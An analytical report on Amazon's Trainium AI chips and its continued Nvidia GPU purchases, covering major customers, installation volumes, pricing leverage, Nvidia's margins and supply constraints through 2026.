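Anthropic is by far the largest user of Trainium chips. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis described it as the only large outside customer for Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on AWS technologies, including Trainium and Graviton. The agreement gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Amazon expected to bring a significant amount of Trainium3 online for it during 2026.

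Five gigawatts would power about five million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI lists each chip at 500 watts and assumes that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so a million chips need about 1 gigawatt. The real number will be lower if newer chips draw more power each, or if Anthropic takes less than the 5-gigawatt maximum.

Amazon owns part of Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, most of it from its investments in Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment to Trainium is good evidence that the chips can train and run leading models, but because of Amazon's stake, it is weaker evidence that a company with no ties to Amazon would choose them.

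Amazon's Bedrock service also runs most of its inference on Trainium, according to Schultz in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies in a decade*, an article on Amazon's site. 智通财经 reports Amazon's claim that nearly 80% of the 100 largest American companies use Trainium through Bedrock. Amazon picks the chip, so most of these companies probably didn't choose Trainium themselves.

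Fewer companies have chosen the chip themselves. Uber is piloting Trainium3 for training, and Amazon names Pinterest and several start-ups, such as Poolside, Decart and Neura Robotics, as customers. Schultz writes that Odyssey, which builds models that simulate physics, got nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar from Trainium as from "alternatives", but does not identify them. Amazon doesn't say how many chips any of these customers use, but the numbers are probably small compared with Anthropic's.

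As of spring 2026, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for most of that.

### The Nvidia purchases

OpenAI first came to AWS for Nvidia's chips. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. It gives OpenAI hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs for running ChatGPT and training new models. The companies aimed to have all this capacity in place before the end of 2026. The announcement does not mention Trainium.

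Less than four months later, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would expand the contract by $100 billion over eight years and use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 capacity. That capacity begins to ramp up in 2027. In the same announcement, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion immediately and the rest when certain conditions are met. Amazon is helping to finance a customer for its own chip, as it is with Anthropic.

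Amazon still buys Nvidia GPUs in large numbers. In March AWS (2026) announced that it would add more than a million, including Blackwell and Rubin models, starting in 2026. Nellis reported for Reuters that deliveries would run through 2027 and that the deal also covered Nvidia's networking equipment and its Groq inference chips. Amazon is buying the networking equipment even though AWS has spent years perfecting its own.

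In August, Amazon announced another two million Nvidia GPUs for 2027 and 2028, saying that demand had exceeded its March expectations. The two companies also plan to build data centres with 100,000 GPUs for classified work by the US government.

The two announcements total more than three million GPUs. The companies did not disclose the price in March, but at Epoch AI's estimate of $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300, three million would cost $114 billion to $147 billion. Amazon presumably gets a volume discount, but Rubin GPUs may cost more.

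### One chip every 14 seconds

In October 2026 Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported. A year has 31,536,000 seconds:

31,536,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million chips a year

This figure includes accelerators of every make and is close to an earlier count. In April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had added more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, more than half of them Trainium. That means more than 1.05 million were Trainium, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 million for 2025.

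The Nvidia announcements give some idea of Trainium's possible future share. The table assumes that Nvidia's deliveries are spread evenly over the years Amazon named and that Amazon keeps installing 2.25 million chips a year.

| Year | Announced Nvidia GPUs, millions | Room for Trainium and others, millions | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 78% |
| 2027 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 33% |
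| 2028 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 56% |

Over the three years, the announced GPUs would make up three million of the 6.75 million chips installed, leaving 56% for Trainium and any other make. Trainium could therefore remain more than half of the chips Amazon installs, despite the commitments to Nvidia. GPUs that Amazon ordered before March, perhaps including OpenAI's, would lower the share left in 2026. Faster installation would raise the share left in later years, and Amazon expects to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027.

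It is also unclear how many Nvidia GPUs Amazon already has. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns AI chips attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Amazon and about 21% to Microsoft. Nine per cent of the GPUs that Nvidia sold outside China from January to late October 2025 would be about 270,000. Yet if Trainium made up just over half of the 2.1 million chips Amazon counted in April, the rest came to almost a million. Haranas reports that Garman claimed in December that AWS had built "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs". Trainium's share may have been well above half, Amazon may include smaller GPUs that Epoch AI leaves out, or Amazon may have bought far more from Nvidia than Epoch AI estimates.

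Even an exact chip count would not show how much of Amazon's computing Trainium does. If Amazon installed equal numbers of Trainium3s and GB300s, Trainium would supply about a third of their combined theoretical FP8 speed. With Rubin GPUs in place of the GB300s, it would supply about 13%. But in the AgentX test, a Trainium3 did about as much work as a GB300, so Trainium's share of actual inference alongside GB300s could be closer to half.

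Nvidia's share of the spending is much larger. A Trainium2 costs about $4,000 and an Nvidia GPU about $40,000, so with equal numbers of each, roughly nine-tenths of the chip budget would go to Nvidia. Trainium3 probably costs more than Trainium2, but not enough to change this conclusion.

### Why Amazon buys both

The simplest reason Amazon still buys from Nvidia is that customers ask for Nvidia's chips. Jassy wrote in his 2026 letter to Amazon's shareholders that AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA". Their software depends on CUDA, which is costly to leave. A cloud company that offered these customers only its own chip would lose many of them to a competitor. Epoch AI also thinks Amazon is unlikely to cut its Nvidia purchases sharply, because Nvidia's chips are still the most popular choice and Amazon would risk losing market share.

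Losing a customer would cost Amazon more than the rent on the GPUs. Jassy says companies want to run AI close to their existing data and applications, and that they buy more of AWS's other services as they use more AI. A customer who comes for Nvidia's GPUs may also try Trainium later. OpenAI did within four months, although Amazon's $50 billion investment makes it hard to tell how much the chip itself influenced that decision.

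Amazon also cannot meet demand with Trainium alone. In the same letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had largely sold out, that customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3, and that they had reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability. AWS still had demand it could not serve. By July, customers had reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Nvidia GPUs can therefore bring in revenue that Amazon would otherwise miss.

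That argument holds only if Amazon is short of chips. In the autumn of 2025, Jassy thought electricity might be the industry's bottleneck and that chips could become the bottleneck later, according to Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* When power is the limit, Nvidia racks use electricity that Trainium could have used, so buying GPUs adds no capacity. Amazon would then have to be buying them because customers prefer them or because they earn more per megawatt.

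Amazon prefers to use Trainium where it can. Jassy expects the chip to save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it reaches full scale, and to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference compared with using other companies' chips. This helps explain why Amazon runs most of Bedrock's inference on Trainium. Customers who rent the machines directly choose their own chips, and enough of them want Nvidia's to justify an order for two million more GPUs.

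## Do in-house chips give cloud companies leverage over Nvidia?

In-house chips give cloud companies some leverage over Nvidia, but so far this has not visibly lowered Nvidia's prices. Nvidia's gross margin is about the same as it was three years ago, and its revenue is more than six times as large. The clearest effect of rival chips is that Nvidia now invests in the AI laboratories that might otherwise choose them.

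### What a GPU is worth to Amazon

If Nvidia asks too much, Amazon can install Trainium instead, so in theory Nvidia cannot charge much more than Trainium would cost for the same work. With power, buildings and networking included, the most Amazon should pay is:

highest price per GPU-hour = in-house cost per hour × (GPU throughput ÷ in-house throughput) + switching cost avoided

The switching cost is what Amazon would lose by going without the GPU. It includes the engineering work of moving software to Trainium and the business of customers who refuse to move. In the AgentX test, at about 250 tokens a second, Trainium3 processed 1.036 times as many tokens as GB300:

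$1.05 × (1 ÷ 1.036) ≈ $1.01, plus the switching cost

At the other speeds in the test, the result is at most $1.17. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs its owner $2.31 an hour, so the switching cost would have to be at least $1.14 an hour to justify buying one.

At Amazon's scale, engineering adds little to the cost of each GPU-hour. A team costing $10 million a year adds 11 cents per GPU-hour if its work is spread over 10,000 GPUs, but more than $11 if it is spread over 100, so a small customer will insist on Nvidia however cheap Trainium is. Amazon will pay at most what it earns in rent for the GPUs that serve such customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that most of Nvidia's GPUs in AWS serve outside customers.

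The formula also assumes that Amazon could install more Trainium chips if it wanted to, but Trainium is scarce, and when it is sold out, the alternative to installing a GPU may be leaving the rack empty. In October, Jassy told investors that short-term capacity on older Trainium chips was selling for more than in the first half of the year, according to 鲍's Chinese translation of the call in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

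Some work also suits Nvidia's chips better. If Trainium3 runs a task at less than 45% of GB300's speed ($1.05 ÷ $2.31), GB300 is cheaper for that task even if switching to Trainium costs nothing. That could happen with research code that needs kernels nobody has written for Trainium, or with models limited by FP4 arithmetic.

Amazon's position is weaker still with Nvidia's newest GPU. The table applies the formula to both generations, leaving out the switching cost.

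| GPU and source of its speed | Most Amazon should pay per hour | Estimated cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, AgentX test | $1.01 to $1.17 | $2.31 |
| Vera Rubin, Garman's estimate | $2.53 to $2.92 | $3.57 |
| Vera Rubin, Nvidia's own figures | about $11.80 | $3.57 |

The second row assumes that Garman's 2.5-fold gain over GB300 is per GPU. The third uses Rubin's 3.3-fold lead over Trainium3 in tokens per dollar. The true figure is probably between the two, but Chen and colleagues ranked Rubin above Trainium3 on performance per dollar, which puts the ceiling above $3.57. On that evidence, Trainium3 gives Amazon no reason to refuse Nvidia's price for Rubin. Trainium4 may change that in the second half of 2027, though Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra that year and Feynman in 2028.

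### Discounts and investments

The best-known claim about leverage concerns OpenAI, which was a chip customer rather than a cloud company at the time. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before using any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them. The Decoder reported this as a negotiated discount, but its report relies on the same analysis.

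The saving may not have been a lower price per GPU. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia protects its position at the leading laboratories by investing in them, because price cuts would reduce its margins and frighten its shareholders. If Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, the laboratory has more cash but pays the same price for its GPUs. It saves money only if Nvidia overpays for the shares or offers better terms than other investors would. The 30% is therefore one firm's estimate of what the whole arrangement was worth to OpenAI, and weak evidence that Nvidia sells GPUs to anyone at 30% off.

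Huang's account supports the claim about investment. He said Anthropic turned to Google's and Amazon's chips because those companies invested billions in it early on, when Nvidia could not. He said he had failed to understand that AI laboratories needed such large investments from a supplier, and that he would not repeat the mistake. Dwarkesh Patel cited reports that Nvidia had since invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Rival chips seem to have changed Nvidia's behavior, but the money went to AI laboratories, not to the cloud companies that design the chips.

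Huang said that Nvidia keeps to the prices it quotes, even if demand "goes through the roof", and never sells to the highest bidder. He did not say that every customer gets the same quote, so Nvidia may still give volume discounts.

The evidence that buyers can get a cheaper offer elsewhere is stronger. SemiAnalysis calculates that outside buyers pay about 19% less for Google's TPU than for Nvidia's B200, and 34% less than for the B300, to do the same work at the same speed per user. A large AI lab can use that offer to bargain with Nvidia, or accept it, as Anthropic did.

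### Nvidia's margins

If custom chips were forcing Nvidia to cut its prices widely, its gross margin should be falling.

| Quarter ending | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 18.1 | 75% |
| October 2024 | 35.1 | 74.6% |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 73.4% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% |

The 2023 figures are from the investment research firm Morningstar, which gives an adjusted margin. The others are from Nvidia's results for October 2025 and October 2026. In the latest quarter, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue, more than seven times as much as three years earlier. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

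A big discount for hyperscalers would be hard to hide in these figures. Dwarkesh Patel put the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from the five largest at 60%. Suppose Nvidia started with a 75% margin and cut their prices by 30%. Each dollar of sales would shrink to 82 cents, while the cost of making the goods stayed at 25 cents:

(0.82 − 0.25) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 70%

Nvidia's margin fell further than that, to 60.5%, in the quarter ending April 2025, which the table leaves out. The main cause was a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 71%, close to the figure in the example. It has since returned to about 75%, so a lasting discount of that size is unlikely. Lower production costs could offset a discount's effect on the margin, but memory, the largest part of a B200's production cost, has become more expensive.

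Smaller concessions might not show up in Nvidia's margin. A discount for one customer would barely change the average, and Nvidia's investments in laboratories do not count as a cost of sales. The margin also cannot show what Nvidia would have charged if TPUs and Trainium did not exist. With GPUs in short supply, Nvidia might have charged more.

The growth in orders also suggests that the hyperscalers have little power to refuse Nvidia. Amazon tripled its announced purchases between March and August 2026. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. Larger orders can earn lower prices, though, so Amazon may have received a discount.

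### Huang's reply to custom chips

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that no platform had better performance per total cost of ownership than Nvidia's. He complained that Amazon and Google would not submit Trainium and the TPU to public benchmarks, and invited Amazon to demonstrate the 40% advantage he said it was always claiming. Seven months later, Amazon submitted results showing about twice the inference per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Huang's claim still holds only because of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform.

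Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a custom chip does not need to be better than Nvidia's, just not more than 70% worse, because Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price. Huang replied that the companies that help design custom chips have margins of about 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?" For two chips that cost the same to make, the answer would be 14%:

- Nvidia's price at a 70% margin: cost ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.33 × cost
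- Design partner's price at a 65% margin: cost ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.86 × cost

The comparison leaves out much of the difference. Epoch AI's estimates for Ironwood imply that Broadcom earns a margin of about 58%, compared with around 80% for Nvidia on a B200. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches, network cards and cables around the GPU. They estimated that owning an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44% less than owning a GB200. Huang's argument applies even less to Amazon, because Amazon pays its design partners less than Google pays Broadcom.

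Huang's strongest argument was that Trainium's growth was "100% Anthropic", and that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend". This was nearly true of the chips already installed, but as a forecast it was out of date, because OpenAI had signed up for Trainium two months earlier. Even so, two laboratories, both partly financed by Amazon, are a small customer base with which to threaten Nvidia.

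Huang also argued that GPUs leave researchers free to invent new kinds of model, while a chip built around matrix multiplication restricts them. Developers can also find Nvidia's hardware in every cloud. These advantages matter most to the thousands of smaller companies that rent GPUs. The largest laboratories already write their own kernels, though Huang said Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of those laboratories' software.

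### TSMC and scarce memory

Amazon can threaten to replace GPUs with Trainium only if it can get more Trainium chips made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need: advanced silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins processors and memory in one package.

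Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips would take 60% of the output of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia is N3's largest customer. In April, Nvidia had almost $100 billion in purchase commitments for manufacturing, memory and packaging. By August, its memory commitments had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

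Huang said that suppliers build new capacity for Nvidia because they trust it to sell whatever they make, and conceded that this is hard for competitors to match. Nvidia's margins also let it pay more for scarce parts, although bidding up the price of memory would raise its own costs. While these parts are scarce, Amazon can replace fewer GPUs with Trainium chips and so has less leverage over Nvidia's prices. Huang expected each shortage to last no more than two or three years.

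A Trainium3 did about as much work as a GB300 in AgentX with half as much HBM, so it produced about twice as many tokens per gigabyte of HBM. If that holds for other models, Amazon could get more inference than Nvidia from the same supply of memory, which would be an advantage when memory is scarce.

### Nvidia's technology inside Trainium

Amazon will also rely on Nvidia for parts of Trainium itself. In December 2025 it announced that future Trainium chips would support NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's fast links. In August 2026 Amazon said Annapurna would work with NVHBM, a custom form of high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia is developing with memory suppliers.

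Amazon would get faster, more power-efficient memory and links that Nvidia has already tested in its own racks. It could also use one rack design for both Trainium and GPUs. That might give Amazon more leverage in negotiations with Nvidia, because it could decide later in construction which chips to install.

Nvidia would presumably earn money from Trainium racks, where it would otherwise sell little or nothing. A common rack would also make it easier for Amazon's customers to keep using GPUs alongside Trainium. But Nvidia would be helping to improve a competing chip.

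The arrangement weakens Amazon's leverage in one respect. If a future Trainium needs Nvidia's links and memory, a delay or price rise at Nvidia would affect Trainium as well as the GPUs Amazon buys. Amazon could return to the Trainium3 design, which connects chips without NVLink, but that would take engineering time.

### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium for use outside AWS at the end of 2027. Jassy said in October that customers kept asking for this, according to 鲍. Amazon would then compete directly with Nvidia for buyers who want to own their chips.

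Amazon prepared for this in December 2025 by moving Annapurna into a separate organisation that reports to Jassy instead of the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account, so it can benefit from a sale even if the buyer competes with AWS.

AWS's own customers have already reserved most of the supply of this chip. Selling it to outside buyers makes more sense if Amazon runs short of electricity or buildings before it runs short of chips, because the buyers provide their own power and buildings. If chips remain the bottleneck, outside sales reduce the number that AWS can rent out.

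Xie and colleagues expect Amazon to sell Trainium3, which will by then be two years old and have to compete with Nvidia's Rubin and Rubin Ultra. Amazon can still undercut those chips, but Trainium3's cost advantage over GB300 will matter less.

Nvidia has also built ties with many of the likely buyers. Huang said that CoreWeave and other small AI-focused clouds would not exist without Nvidia's support. Patel and colleagues argue that clouds with Nvidia as an investor have a strong incentive to avoid competing chips. Huang denied favouring particular customers and said that Nvidia generally fills orders first come, first served, provided the buyer's data centre is ready. Either way, Nvidia can sell to these companies if a hyperscaler refuses its price.

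### Google and Microsoft

Google is in a stronger position than Amazon because it doesn't need Nvidia for its own most demanding work. It trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's cost of running an Ironwood chip at about $1.03 an hour, almost the same as Trainium3's. Google still needs GPUs for cloud customers who ask for them, so Nvidia keeps some leverage over it.

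Google is also about two years ahead of Amazon in selling its chips to others. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to take up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs at least $38,000 without the rest of the rack.

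A shortage of electricity has limited how far Google can use this advantage. Patel and colleagues write that Google was slow to sign contracts with new data-centre suppliers, sometimes taking up to three years. To get around the problem, Google promised to cover a smaller cloud company's rent if that company could not pay. This allowed TPUs to go into buildings owned by former cryptocurrency miners.

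Microsoft probably has the weakest position of the three. It uses Maia mainly for its own services, so the chip can replace only the GPUs behind those services. Huang said most of Nvidia's customers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, are outside companies. Maia gives Microsoft little to offer them if they want to program the chip themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft also bought more than twice as much from Nvidia as Amazon did in 2025. Maia's pressure on Nvidia's price depends on how many chips Microsoft installs and how much Copilot and OpenAI traffic it moves to them.
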